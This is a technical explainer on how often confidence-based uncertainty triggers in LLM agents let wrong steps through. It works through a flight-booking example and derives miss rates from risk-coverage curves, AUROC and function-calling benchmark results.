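# How often LLM agents fail at steps where their confidence is high

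## Agent steps, confidence scores and uncertainty triggers

A language model is a program that continues text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A language-model agent uses such a model to do a task. The model writes an action, such as a call to a booking system, a click or an edit to a file. Software carries out the action, and the result goes into the text the model reads next. Each round is a step, which *From Uncertainty to Action* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) defines as the agent's reasoning, its action and the resulting observation. The full sequence of steps on one task is the trajectory.

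Agents make mistakes, and some of their actions are hard to undo. Checking every step is slow and expensive, so many systems check only the steps that look doubtful. They give each step a confidence score, a number meant to rise with the chance that the step is correct. An uncertainty trigger is a rule that compares this score with a threshold. If the score is below the threshold, the system checks, retries or escalates the step. Otherwise, it runs the action.

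Flight booking is a convenient example, and Oh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents*, use it too. Suppose a customer asks an airline's agent to move a Friday flight to Saturday morning, and the agent, running without any trigger, leaves this log (the confidence scores are invented):

| Step | What the agent does | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Looks up the booking | 0.95 |
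| 2 | Reads the fare rules, which allow one free change | 0.95 |
| 3 | Searches for flights on Sunday | 0.90 |
| 4 | Picks the earliest morning flight in the results | 0.80 |
| 5 | Rebooks the customer on it and charges a change fee | 0.75 |
| 6 | Emails the new itinerary | 0.95 |

A trigger with a threshold of 0.85 would have fired at steps 4 and 5 but not at the other four, one of which was the search for the wrong day.

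Systems respond differently when a trigger fires. The agent may reconsider its own action, or a person may take over. ReDAct, one of the methods that Li and colleagues compare, hands the step to a stronger model. *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026) describes a small model that can verify or retry the step locally before it sends anything to a large model in the cloud. None of these checks is certain to repair the step, but a step that never sets off the trigger isn't checked.

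### Where the confidence score comes from

The simplest way to get a confidence score is to ask the model for one. In this method, called verbalized confidence, the model states a number next to its action, usually from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 100. This works with any model that follows instructions, including models that companies offer only through a closed interface, and it adds only a few tokens per step. Its weakness, as Oh and colleagues note, is that it lacks a theoretical grounding, so the stated number is not guaranteed to behave like a probability.

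What the model is asked about its confidence, and where, also matters. *Last Step Matters* (2026) compares asking in the last field of the tool call, in the text before the call, and in a separate request after the step, which requires an extra model call each time. The prompt in its main experiments asks how confident the model is that the step "will yield high-value, relevant information". This differs from asking whether the step is correct, since a sensible search can return nothing. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) uses separate scores for doubt about the user's request and confidence in the action. If doubt about the request is high enough, the agent asks the user. Separate scores are useful because the remedies differ. An agent unsure which of two bookings the customer means should ask, while an agent unsure whether it typed the right date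 should check the date.

Token-probability confidence skips the question. At each position a language model computes a probability for every token it could write, and this family of scores uses the probabilities of the tokens that it did write. Ye, Aichberger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling*, test three ways to combine them. They work with negative logarithms, so that higher means less certain. Turned back into confidences between 0 and 1, for a call of L tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_L, the scores are:

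- **Sum:** p₁ × p₂ × … × p_L, the probability of the whole call. (Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities.)
- **Mean:** exp[(log p₁ + … + log p_L) / L], a typical probability per token.
- **Minimum:** the probability of the least likely token.

These scores can differ widely for the same call. Suppose the search in step 3 takes 20 tokens, of which 19 have probability 0.999 and the one for the day has 0.60. The sum score is then 0.59, the minimum 0.60 and the mean 0.97. With a threshold of 0.85, the sum and the minimum set off the trigger, but the mean doesn't, because the other 19 tokens outweigh the doubtful one. The sum also falls as calls get longer, so a call of 300 tokens at 0.999 each scores 0.74 even though none of its tokens is doubtful.

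Entropy also accounts for the tokens that the model did not write. At each position it is −Σ p log p over all candidate tokens. It is zero if one candidate has all the probability, and it grows as the probability spreads out. If the other 0.40 in the example is all on Saturday, the entropy at that position is 0.67 (with natural logarithms). If forty candidates share it equally, the entropy is 2.15. The minimum token probability is 0.60 in both cases. Since high entropy means low confidence, a trigger has to either negate the entropy or fire when it is above the threshold.

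A related score, P(True), is the probability the model gives to the answer "True" when it is shown its finished action and asked whether that action is correct. Computing it takes one more short pass through the model, while the other token scores need almost no extra compute because the model already produces the probabilities. All of these scores require access to those probabilities. Anyone who runs an open-weight model, whose parameters are public, can read them, but the interfaces to frontier chat models hide them, according to *Proxy Confidence* (Zhao, Pandey and Misra, 2026). Oh and colleagues make the weaker claim that most frontier models do not provide them consistently.

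Sampling agreement measures confidence without using probabilities. The operator runs the model several times on the same input, with some randomness, and counts how often it proposes the same thing. In *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026), the score is the fraction of 10 samples that match the answer under evaluation. For an agent, the samples are proposed actions, drawn before anything runs so that actions such as rebooking a customer aren't repeated. This adds roughly one model call per sample at every step. The operator also has to decide when two actions count as the same. Exact text matching treats two calls with their arguments in a different order as a disagreement, so Ye and colleagues also compare the parsed structure of the calls. The number of samples limits the possible scores. With five samples, the score can't fall between 0.8 and 1.0, so a threshold of 0.85 requires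 all five to agree.

The remaining option is to take the score from a second model. Zhao and colleagues give a small open-weight model the agent's context, tool descriptions and proposed action. They ask it whether the call is correct and use the probability of "yes" as the score. Alternatively, they use the probability that the second model assigns to the agent's argument values. A variant of this second score takes the log-probability of those values and subtracts their log-probability when the customer's request is removed. Without that correction, a common value such as "economy class" would score well in almost any booking call, whatever the customer asked for. These methods all work when the agent's own model is closed. The operator has to host the second model, but each score takes only one or two passes over existing text, with little or no generation. *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*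 (2026) has a scoring model judge a whole customer-service trajectory instead. The operator can use that score to hold back a finished result for review, but it comes too late to stop an individual step.

### Thresholds in published triggers

*Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Zhang, Choubey and colleagues, 2026) describes AUQ, a method that uses verbalized confidence. With each action, the agent states its confidence as a number from 0 to 1 and explains why it chose that number. If the number is below a threshold, the system discards the action, shows the agent its own explanation and samples three new attempts, each with up to three rounds of revision. The threshold is 0.85 by default and 0.95 for writing research reports. Zhang and colleagues tried 0.8, 0.85, 0.9 and 0.95.

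These thresholds are close together but cause very different amounts of checking. In one set of runs where the agent could see its full history, the trigger fired on 35.5% of steps at a threshold of 0.85 and on 77.3% at 0.9. This is probably because models state round numbers. In a 50-step household log that Zhang and colleagues print, every confidence score is a multiple of 0.05. A step at exactly 0.85 passes a threshold of 0.85 but fails one of 0.9, so a small increase in the threshold can make the trigger fire on many more steps.

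Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *OS-Kairos*, built an agent that operates phone apps from screenshots and gives each action a score from 1 to 5. It learned the scores from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, which graded an earlier agent's actions by comparing them with its own. In the grading instructions, a 5 means that the action will definitely achieve the current goal, a 4 that it very likely will, and a 3 that it has a certain chance. With the default threshold of 4, the agent acts alone on a 4 or 5 and asks a person at 3 or below. During the collection of training data, however, the system accepted only a 5 as correct and carried out GPT-4o's action at any lower score, so it replaced actions scored 4, which the trained agent carries out by default without asking.

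One can also calculate the threshold from costs. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) shows that the cheapest threshold is 1 − (cost of a review / cost of an error) if the agent's confidence is calibrated, meaning that actions with a confidence of 0.8 are right 80% of the time. If a review costs $3 and a wrong booking costs $10, the threshold is 0.7; if a wrong booking costs $60, it is 0.95. With a threshold of 0.95, an agent that overstates its confidence by 0.1 will act alone whenever its true chance of being right is at least 0.85.

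*Do I Need the Cloud?* sets its thresholds on validation data and makes them stricter for actions that change something. This rule is sensible, but in the booking log it applies the stricter threshold to the rebooking in step 5 and the looser one to the search in step 3, where the problem starts.

All of these are fixed cut-offs. A quota instead checks a set share of steps, such as the least confident 30%, whatever their scores. Ye and colleagues use that share when they calculate what a system gains by withholding its least certain calls. On the booking log, a cut-off of 0.7 checks nothing, because no score is that low, while a quota of one third checks steps 4 and 5. If an agent overstates every confidence by the same amount, a quota still checks the same steps, because only the order of the scores matters, but a cut-off checks fewer. A quota gives a predictable workload, but a running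 agent cannot rank its present step against steps it has yet to take. In practice, the operator has to find the value below which 30% of past scores fall and use that as a cut-off, which maintains the quota only as long as new tasks resemble the old ones.

### Three meanings of "failing step"

Judging a trigger also requires knowing which steps failed. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, distinguish between a step's confidence, that step's success and the task's success, and they point out that somebody has to choose what counts as a successful step. Studies define step success in three main ways.

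A step can be **wrong in itself**, meaning it was a mistake given what the agent knew at the time. Two steps in the booking log are wrong in this sense. Step 3 searches the wrong day, and step 5 charges a fee that the fare rules waive. Step 4 is a reasonable choice from a list for the wrong day, so it doesn't count. An annotator who compared each step only with the customer's request would count step 4 as well.

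Other studies count only the **first mistake**, the earliest step that annotators judge to be wrong. The reasoning is that later errors often follow from the first one. In this example, only step 3 counts. The rule excludes the fee error in step 5, even though it is unrelated to the day of the flight.

The third rule counts **every step of a failed task** as a failure. The customer ends up on a Sunday flight, so all six steps count, including the flawless lookup in step 1. Researchers can apply this rule without annotating individual steps, since most test environments report whether the task succeeded. The rule can also miss steps that were wrong. If the agent had noticed the wrong day at step 4, searched again and rebooked correctly without charging the customer, the task would have succeeded and no steps would count as failures, even though the search in step 3 was still wrong. Lin and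 colleagues make the same point about agents that retry, noting that a failed step settles the outcome of the task only if nothing later can repair it.

The miss rate is the share of failing steps whose confidence is at or above the threshold, so that the trigger does not fire on them. In the booking log, a trigger with a threshold of 0.85 misses one of two failing steps if we count the steps that are wrong in themselves, the only one if we count first mistakes, and four of six if we count every step of the failed task.

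## How to calculate the share of failures a trigger misses

A reader can count the missed failures in the six-step booking log by hand. Published experiments cover hundreds or thousands of steps, and papers seldom report this count, but many report figures from which a reader can calculate it.

Those figures come from research on selective classification, in which a classifier (a program that sorts inputs such as photographs into categories) may decline to answer. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) lists papers by Chow from 1957 and 1970 among the earliest studies. It describes a trade-off between coverage, the share of inputs that the classifier answers, and selective risk, the error rate among those answers. For an agent, "answering" means running a step unchecked and "declining" means checking it. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural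 Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) applied selective classification to deep networks with the same threshold rule that agent triggers use. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) applies it to language models that verify scientific claims.

### The miss rate from a risk-coverage curve

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 steps. It gives 900 of them a confidence of 0.98 and the other 100 a confidence of 0.60, and the trigger has a threshold of 0.9. Annotators then mark every step as right or wrong:

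| | Wrong | Right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence 0.98 (runs unchecked) | 18 | 882 | 900 |
| Confidence 0.60 (trigger fires) | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Total | 58 | 942 | 1,000 |

Of the 58 wrong steps, 18 had high confidence, so the miss rate, M for short, is 18/58, or 31%.

Papers rarely print the cells of this table. They are more likely to give the coverage c (90% here), the selective risk r (18/900, or 2%) and the overall error rate e (58/1,000, or 5.8%). That is enough, because the probability that a step is both confident and wrong is c × r:

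M = P(confident and wrong) / P(wrong) = c × r / e

With the numbers above, 0.90 × 0.02 / 0.058 is again 0.31. A risk-coverage curve plots r against c as the threshold moves, so each point gives a value of M. The value of r at 100% coverage is e.

*Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv, 2018) plots such a curve for a network that sorts small photographs into 100 categories. The network is wrong on about 29% of all the photographs and on about 6% of the half where it is most confident. M at that point is 0.5 × 0.06 / 0.29, or about 10%.

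Rounding can make M inaccurate when errors are rare. If a paper reports an error rate of 5% across all steps and 3% among the steps left unchecked after checking 20%, the formula gives an M of 48%, but the unrounded error rates could put it anywhere from 36% to 62%. Ye and colleagues publish curves averaged over eight models, and applying the formula to such a curve gives an average miss rate weighted toward the models with more errors.

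The precision of M also depends on the number of errors, not the number of steps. If a trigger misses 18 of 58 errors in 1,000 steps, the 95% confidence interval for M runs from about 21% to 44%. This calculation assumes that errors are independent, but Lin and colleagues found that errors within a trajectory are correlated, so the true interval is usually wider.

### Chance level and floor

A miss rate is hard to interpret without the coverage. If a trigger picks steps at random, the steps it leaves alone have the same error rate as steps overall, so r equals e and M equals c. For example, checking a random 10% of steps misses 90% of the errors. Random triggers that fired as often as AUQ's at thresholds of 0.85 and 0.9 would miss 64.5% and 22.7% of the errors, respectively. A stricter threshold therefore lowers M even if the scores contain no information.

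This also explains why the trigger misses four of six failures in the booking log when every step of the failed booking counts as a failure, because it lets four of the six steps through. Under that rule, a score can't beat chance within a single failed task, only across many tasks, by being lower in the failed ones than in the successful ones.

There is also a limit on how low M can go when the number of checks is fixed. Let a be the abstention rate, the share of steps that the system checks, so that a = 1 − c. In N steps there are eN errors and aN checks. Each check catches at most one error, so at least (e − a)N errors get through whenever errors outnumber checks:

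M ≥ max(0, (e − a) / e)

If an agent is wrong on 40% of its steps and the operator can check only 10%, M can't fall below 75%. Random checking would give 90%, so a perfect confidence score would lower M by only 15 percentage points. Geifman and colleagues plot the same limit as a curve. With a perfect ordering, the selective risk stays at zero until coverage reaches 1 − e, where e is the error rate (71% coverage for their photographs), and then rises.

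In the 1,000-step example, there are 100 checks and only 58 errors, so a perfect trigger would miss none. Checking 100 steps at random would miss 90% of the errors on average, and this trigger misses 31%.

### Calibrated scores and confident mistakes

The scores in that example are perfectly calibrated (882 of 900 is 98%, and 60 of 100 is 60%), yet the trigger misses almost a third of the errors. This is because there are nine times as many steps in the high-confidence group, so even a 2% error rate produces 18 errors there, compared with 40 in the other group.

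Having fewer doubtful steps makes M higher. If the agent has 990 steps at 0.98 and only 10 at 0.60, still perfectly calibrated, the expected errors are 19.8 and 4, and M rises to 83%. This is a better agent, since its overall error rate has dropped from 5.8% to 2.4%. But most of the errors that remain are in places where it had no particular doubt. (Chance is now 99%, so the scores are still useful.)

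Ye and colleagues describe an extreme case, an agent that is right half the time and always reports a confidence of 0.5. It is perfectly calibrated, but its score is the same for right and wrong steps. A threshold of 0.9 would trigger a check on every step, a threshold of 0.5 would trigger none, and a quota would amount to checking steps at random.

Calibrated confidence scores make it possible to estimate M without annotators. If the scores are calibrated, the expected error rate of any group of steps is one minus its mean confidence, so M is approximately c × (1 − mean confidence of the unchecked steps) / (1 − mean confidence of all steps). The calibration has to hold for the steps in question. Lin and colleagues found that pooling all parts of a trajectory can hide overconfidence that appears only in the later parts, where the estimate would be wrong.

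M and the error rate among confident steps are easy to confuse because both have the same 18 errors in the numerator. Dividing by all 58 errors gives M, which is 31% and matters to someone who relies on the trigger to catch mistakes. Dividing by the 900 confident steps gives the error rate, 2%, which is the chance that a given unchecked step is wrong. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, consider this the right number for a patient whose diagnosis the system has already accepted. Dividing by all 1,000 steps gives 1.8%, which they call the generalized risk. Multiplying that by the number of steps in a task gives the expected number of unchecked mistakes, which is 0.9 for a task of 50 steps.

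A guarantee about the error rate among confident answers can therefore leave M high. Geifman and El-Yaniv built an algorithm that picks a threshold so that this error rate stays below a chosen target with 99.9% probability. They tested it on a network that sorts photographs into ten categories and is wrong on 6.46% of them. The last column below applies the formula to their results, on the assumption that the half of the photographs they used for testing has that same overall error rate:

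| Target error rate among answers | Coverage | Measured error rate among answers | Miss rate (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 78.6% | 0.92% | 11% |
| 2% | 84.7% | 1.49% | 20% |
| 3% | 89.7% | 2.61% | 36% |
| 5% | 96.0% | 4.86% | 72% |

The algorithm meets the 5% target, and the system still answers 72% of the photographs that the network gets wrong.

Comparisons between scores also depend on how a study fixes the operating point. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) distinguishes minimizing selective risk at a fixed coverage from maximizing coverage at a fixed selective risk. For one network at a fixed coverage, the score with the lowest selective risk also has the lowest M. At a fixed selective risk, the better score has the higher M because it lets the system answer more inputs before reaching that risk, so miss rates are best compared at equal coverage.

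### From AUROC to a miss rate

Many studies of agents report only the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), not coverage or selective risk. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct step has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. It is 0.5 for random scores and 1 when every correct step scores higher than every wrong one.

Calculating a miss rate from an AUROC requires an assumption about how the scores are distributed. A common assumption is that the scores of correct steps and wrong steps each follow a normal distribution, with equal variance. Let both distributions have standard deviation 1, with mean 0 for wrong steps and mean d for correct steps. The difference between a random correct score and a random wrong one then has mean d and standard deviation √2, so AUROC = Φ(d/√2), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution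 that lies below x.

Take an AUROC of 0.76, which is the average that Ye and colleagues report for the sum score on function calls. This corresponds to d = 1.00. Suppose the trigger flags 10% of the correct steps. The threshold is then 1.28 standard deviations below the mean of the correct steps, at −0.28, and 61% of the wrong steps lie above it. For an AUROC of 0.90, d is 1.81, the threshold is at 0.53, and 30% of the wrong steps lie above it. If f is the share of correct steps that the trigger flags, the general formula is:

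M = Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − f) − √2 × Φ⁻¹(AUROC))

| AUROC | M if 5% of correct steps set off the trigger | M if 10% do | M if 30% do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 95% | 90% | 70% |
| 0.60 | 90% | 82% | 57% |
| 0.70 | 82% | 71% | 41% |
| 0.76 | 74% | 61% | 32% |
| 0.80 | 68% | 54% | 25% |
| 0.90 | 43% | 30% | 10% |
| 0.95 | 25% | 15% | 4% |

The share f differs from the share of all steps that the system checks, because f covers only correct steps and the trigger also fires on wrong ones. If 20% of steps are wrong and the AUROC is 0.76, a trigger that flags 10% of the correct steps also flags 39% of the wrong ones, so the system checks 16% of all steps.

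These figures are rough guides, because real scores don't follow bell curves. Verbalized confidence, for example, tends to fall on a few round numbers. Without the bell-curve assumption, an AUROC of 0.76 allows a wide range of M at a given threshold. Suppose every wrong step has higher confidence than 24% of the correct steps and lower confidence than the other 76%. The AUROC is then 0.76, but a trigger that flags the lowest 10% of correct steps catches no errors, so M is 100%. With the same AUROC and trigger, M could be as low as 16%, if 84% of the wrong steps fall just below the threshold and the other 16% have higher confidence than every correct step.

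The AUROC does determine the average of M over all possible quotas, whatever the shape of the distributions. Traub and colleagues derive a formula for the average of the generalized risk over all coverage levels, which they call AUGRC. Dividing it by the error rate gives:

average M = (1 − AUROC) × (1 − e) + e/2

With an error rate of 10%, the average miss rate is 27% for an AUROC of 0.76 and 14% for an AUROC of 0.90. These numbers are much lower than those in the table because the average includes quotas that check most of the agent's steps. Under the bell-curve assumption, with the same error rate and an AUROC of 0.76, the miss rate is 61% when the system checks 13% of the steps.

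### What the area metrics hide

Other studies summarize the whole risk-coverage curve in one number, the area under the curve (AURC), which Geifman and colleagues introduced to compare confidence scores. AURC is the selective risk averaged over all coverage levels, so lower is better. It equals e for random scores and about e + (1 − e) × ln(1 − e) for a perfect ordering, which is 0.048 for their photographs.

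Because the AURC depends so much on the error rate, Geifman and colleagues subtract the area of the perfect ordering. Ye and colleagues go a step further and use a normalized form, NAURC, which is 0 for a perfect ordering and 1 for a random one:

NAURC = (AURC − AURC of a perfect ordering) / (e − AURC of a perfect ordering)

Neither version gives M at a particular threshold. Since r = e × M / c, the AURC is the error rate times the average of M/c. Dividing by c gives extra weight to low coverage, where the system checks nearly every step. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues, 2024) shows that the AURC is equivalent to an error rate in which errors have different weights. Traub and colleagues give a formula for the weight at each position in the confidence ranking. Among 1,000 steps, an error on the most confident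 step counts about 70 times as much as an error on the step ranked 900th. A trigger that runs the 900 most confident steps without checking them misses both errors, and both count equally toward M.

This weighting can reverse a comparison. Traub and colleagues compared two methods on a set of photographs, and the one with lower accuracy and worse ranking got the better AURC. The other method made 446 errors, and a few very confident ones, on photographs that were ambiguous or wrongly labeled, were enough to raise its AURC above the first method's. An annotator's mistake on a step where the agent was very confident would distort the AURC in the same way, but would change M by only one error.

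*Uncertainty Estimation in Autoregressive Structured Prediction* (Malinin and Gales, 2020) defines the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR) as the area between a score's curve and the curve for random ordering, divided by the area between the curves for perfect and random ordering. The PRR is 1 for a perfect ordering, 0 for a random one and negative for one that is worse than random. At a single quota, the corresponding ratio is (c − M) / (c − floor), the fraction of the possible improvement over chance that the score achieves.

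The PRR thus doesn't show how much improvement was possible. Suppose the system checks 30% of steps and the score achieves half of the possible improvement, a ratio of 0.5. If the agent is wrong on 10% of its steps, the floor is zero and M is 35%. If it is wrong on 60% of them, the floor is 50% and M is 60%.

Studies also calculate the PRR over different ranges of rejection rates, so a PRR of 0.5 can mean different things in different studies. Ye and colleagues stop at 30% or 50% rejection. *ReDAct* (2026) stops at 50% to prevent heavy rejection from inflating the quality of what remains. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) continues to 100% and assigns perfect quality to the empty set that remains.

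Tied scores are a problem for all of these curves, and ties are normal when agents state only a few round numbers. To check 30% of the 1,000 steps in the earlier example, the operator would have to pick 200 of the 900 steps with a confidence of 0.98. A random pick gives an M of 24% on average, but M could be anything from 0% to 31% depending on which steps are picked. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jäger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) found that an existing AURC program treated tied items as if they had an order, which added considerable noise. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* keeps tied responses in their input order, so its PRR can depend on how the file is sorted.

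### Rescaled scores

AUROC, NAURC and PRR depend only on the order of the scores. Ye and colleagues point out that any strictly increasing transformation, including common recalibration methods such as Platt scaling, leaves them unchanged. M also stays the same at a fixed quota, but it can change completely at a fixed cut-off.

Suppose someone replaces every score in the 1,000-step example with its fifth root. The 0.98 becomes 0.996 and the 0.60 becomes 0.903. With a cut-off of 0.9, the trigger now never fires and M goes from 31% to 100%. With a quota of 10%, it is still 31%. Such a change is easy to make by accident: for calls of exactly five tokens, the mean token score is the fifth root of the sum score. (For calls of different lengths, switching between these scores can also change the order, and then M can change at a fixed quota too.)

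A risk-coverage curve is therefore enough to calculate M for a system that checks the least confident 30% of steps. For a system that checks every step with confidence below 0.85, you also need the share of steps that scored at least 0.85.

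## Function calls scored by the model's own token probabilities

Function calls are well suited to measuring miss rates because a program can compare each call with a known correct one. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard is a public benchmark with user requests, definitions of the functions a model may call, and the correct calls. In one example, the user asks for 20 minutes of Taylor Swift and 15 minutes of Maroon 5, and the model is given a function that plays an artist's songs for a set time. Ye and colleagues gave 1,000 such requests to eight open-weight models of 0.5 to 12 billion parameters and tested how well different confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones.

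Each request is a single turn, so a step here is one response, which may contain several calls. A step fails if its syntax tree (the parsed structure of function names and arguments) doesn't match a correct answer. Ye and colleagues left out responses that a program can't parse, 3.4% on average, because those never run.

The requests come from five tasks. *Simple* offers one function and needs one call. *Multiple* offers several functions, and the model has to pick the right one. *Parallel* needs several calls, and *Parallel-Multiple* combines both difficulties. In *Irrelevance*, the function offered can't do the job, so the model should call nothing. Ye and colleagues kept only the *Irrelevance* requests where a model made a call anyway, all of which count as errors.

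### Wrong calls that run when the system checks 30%

The risk-coverage curves show what happens when a system withholds the 30% of calls with the lowest confidence. The score is a variant of the sum score that leaves out purely syntactic tokens. The miss rate M follows from the formula c × r / e:

| Task | Error rate, all calls | Error rate, remaining 70% | Miss rate (derived) | Range allowed by rounding |
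|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 8% | 4% | 35% | 29–39% |
| Multiple | 10% | 5% | 35% | 30–41% |
| Parallel | 16% | 10% | 44% | 40–47% |
| Parallel-Multiple | 21% | 14% | 47% | 44–50% |
| Simple + Irrelevance | 25% | 15% | 42% | 40–44% |
| All five | 20% | 10% | 35% | 32–38% |

On Parallel-Multiple, accuracy is 79% across all calls and 86% on the 70% that run unchecked, so M, the share of wrong calls that still run, is 0.7 × 0.14 / 0.21, or 47%. On Simple, accuracy rises from just under 92% to 96%, and M is about 35%. For the four answerable tasks together, with a separate 30% quota for each, M is 41%. Checking 30% of calls at random would miss 70% of the errors.

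The score misses more on Parallel-Multiple than on Simple, even though its AUROC is 0.78 on both, partly because the same number of checks has to cover more errors. Under the bell-curve assumption, an AUROC of 0.78 and a 30% quota give an M of 32% at Simple's error rate and 38% at Parallel-Multiple's. The rest of the difference may come from averaging over models, since the weak models contribute most of the errors and have the highest floors.

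Even when a system runs only the tenth of calls with the highest confidence, about 2% of those calls are wrong on Simple and Multiple, 5% on Parallel and 7% on Parallel-Multiple. That 7% is a third of the overall error rate on Parallel-Multiple, so raising the confidence threshold removes errors fairly slowly.

The errors counted in M exclude unparseable responses, which are also failures but which the software always stops. Including them would improve M for the four answerable tasks from 41% to about 32%.

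Some of the benchmark's verdicts may also be wrong. For *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Vaghasiya, Bhat et al., 2026), experts reviewed 200 verdicts from a later version of the leaderboard and disagreed with 40. This could matter a lot for M, because a correct call that the benchmark marks as wrong will often have high confidence. On Simple, 8 of every 100 calls count as wrong and 2.8 of those get through. If 2 of the 2.8 were correct, M would be 13% instead of 35%. However, the 40 disagreements may be weak evidence about these tasks, because the cases the paper describes in detail come from multi-turn tasks, where the benchmark compares the final state of a simulator. Ye and colleagues used single-turn requests and compared syntax trees.

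### Differences between confidence scores

Ye and colleagues also report the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR) up to 30% rejection, which allows a rough comparison of M between scores. If a score achieves the same fraction of the possible improvement at exactly 30% as it does on average up to there, and a perfect score would catch every error at that quota, M is 0.7 × (1 − PRR). The figures below are for the four answerable tasks combined, and each model has equal weight:

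| Confidence score | AUROC | PRR up to 30% | Rough miss rate at 30% (derived) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, meaningful tokens only | 0.78 | 0.44 | 39% |
| Semantic entropy, calls compared by syntax tree | 0.74 | 0.43 | 40% |
| Sum | 0.76 | 0.40 | 42% |
| Semantic entropy, calls compared by exact text | 0.72 | 0.38 | 43% |
| Minimum | 0.72 | 0.29 | 50% |
| Mean | 0.71 | 0.29 | 50% |
| P(True) | 0.68 | 0.24 | 53% |
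| Number of tokens | 0.61 | 0.15 | 60% |

Semantic entropy is a sampling method. The operator draws ten responses, groups those that mean the same thing, and computes the entropy over the groups from their probabilities.

The derived miss rates are approximate. They are a few points too high under the bell-curve assumption, because a score achieves more of the possible improvement as the quota grows, and too low for a model that is wrong on more than 30% of its calls. The PRR for a single model typically has a standard error of about 0.05, which corresponds to 3.5 points of M, so the differences among the first four rows may be noise.

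The sum score takes less compute than the semantic entropies because it needs no extra samples. The minimum and the mean have almost the same AUROC as semantic entropy with exact text, but on this estimate they miss about 7 percentage points more of the errors. This can happen because AUROC reflects all quotas, while the estimate uses only the 30% quota.

### Why a wrong call can have high confidence

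Ye and colleagues show a wrong response from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, along with the probability of each token. The model wrote one call to look up wars and economic events in France from 1800 to 1900, and two to look up the market value of Rodin's sculptures *The Thinker* and *The Kiss*. It added year=1882 to the last call, although the function has no year parameter.

Nearly every token in this response has a probability close to 1. Fewer than five show any doubt. Some of these belong to the invented argument, but another is an opening bracket with a double quotation mark, where the model might have written a single one. That choice makes no difference to what the call does, yet it lowers the sum score just as a doubtful argument would. Sampling finds nothing wrong here: all the sampled responses mean the same as the wrong one, so a trigger based on agreement would let the call through. (A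 program that compares the call with the function's definition would reject it without any confidence score.)

Across the eight models, the average token probability is 0.97 on function calls and 0.71 on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that models answer in ordinary prose. Ten samples fall into an average of 3.4 groups with different meanings for function calls and 6.4 for the questions. The prompt for a function call already contains the function names, parameter names and format, so most tokens are easy to predict.

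This is why the mean score hides the model's doubt, as it did in the flight search. The mean is near 0.97, while accuracy is below 90%. Calls would probably seldom score below a cut-off of 0.85.

With a quota, the mean score falls further behind the sum when the calls differ more in length. Within a single task, the two do about equally well (0.76 for the mean and 0.77 for the sum on Simple, 0.72 and 0.71 on Parallel). When Ye and colleagues mix Multiple with Parallel-Multiple, the mean falls to 0.71 and the sum stays at 0.77. Responses with several calls are longer and more often wrong, and the sum score falls with length, so some of the sum's lead probably comes from length alone.

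### What restricting the score to meaningful tokens changes

Ye and colleagues tried to exclude uncertainty that doesn't affect correctness by scoring only the tokens where a different choice could make the call right or wrong. These tokens determine whether the model calls a function, which function it calls, which parameters it includes, what values they take, and where a list of calls or parameters ends. Equals signs, required brackets and the later pieces of a function name are left out. For one of the models, about 54% of the tokens remain. The selection uses only the syntax of the model's output, so an operator can apply it without knowing the right answer.

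Skipping tokens mainly improves calibration. On the combined tasks, it lowers the calibration error of the sum score (roughly, the average gap between confidence and accuracy) from 0.147 to 0.091. The full sum score is underconfident in these tests, and skipping tokens raises the score.

The ranking hardly changes. Average AUROC rises from 0.76 to 0.78, but when Ye and colleagues compared the two scores model by model, the median difference on the combined tasks was zero. PRR improves slightly on every combination of tasks, though they did not test these improvements for significance. In the table above, the PRR improvement corresponds to about 3 points of M.

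At a fixed cut-off, the restriction can even raise M. The sum score is a product of probabilities, so removing factors never lowers it, and the trigger fires on the same calls or fewer. An operator who switches to the restricted score therefore has to choose the cut-off again.

When the model gives a wrong value a probability near 1, changing which tokens are scored doesn't help, because a score can only reflect uncertainty that is present in the output's token probabilities.

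### A fixed cut-off of 0.9

Subramani, Eisner and colleagues (2025), in *MICE for CATs*, tested a confidence cut-off with three Llama models of 3 and 8 billion parameters and 750 requests for 50 tools. They measured confidence as the product of the call's token probabilities, excluding formatting tokens. Using the minimum probability instead made little difference. They counted a call as wrong unless it exactly matched the reference. In their high-risk setting, the agent runs a call if its confidence in the call is above 0.9. It gains 1 point for a right call, loses 9 for a wrong one, and gets 0 for running nothing.

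All three models did worse than an agent that never calls a tool, averaging −0.32, −0.58 and −1.53 per request. The break-even error rate is 10%, so each model got more than 10% of its calls above the cut-off wrong.

The worst model's score allows tighter limits. If the agent runs a share c of its calls and a share r of those are wrong, its average score is c × (1 − 10r). The worst model's average was −1.53, so at least 25% of its calls with confidence above 0.9 were wrong, and between 17% and 25% of all requests led to a wrong call above that threshold.

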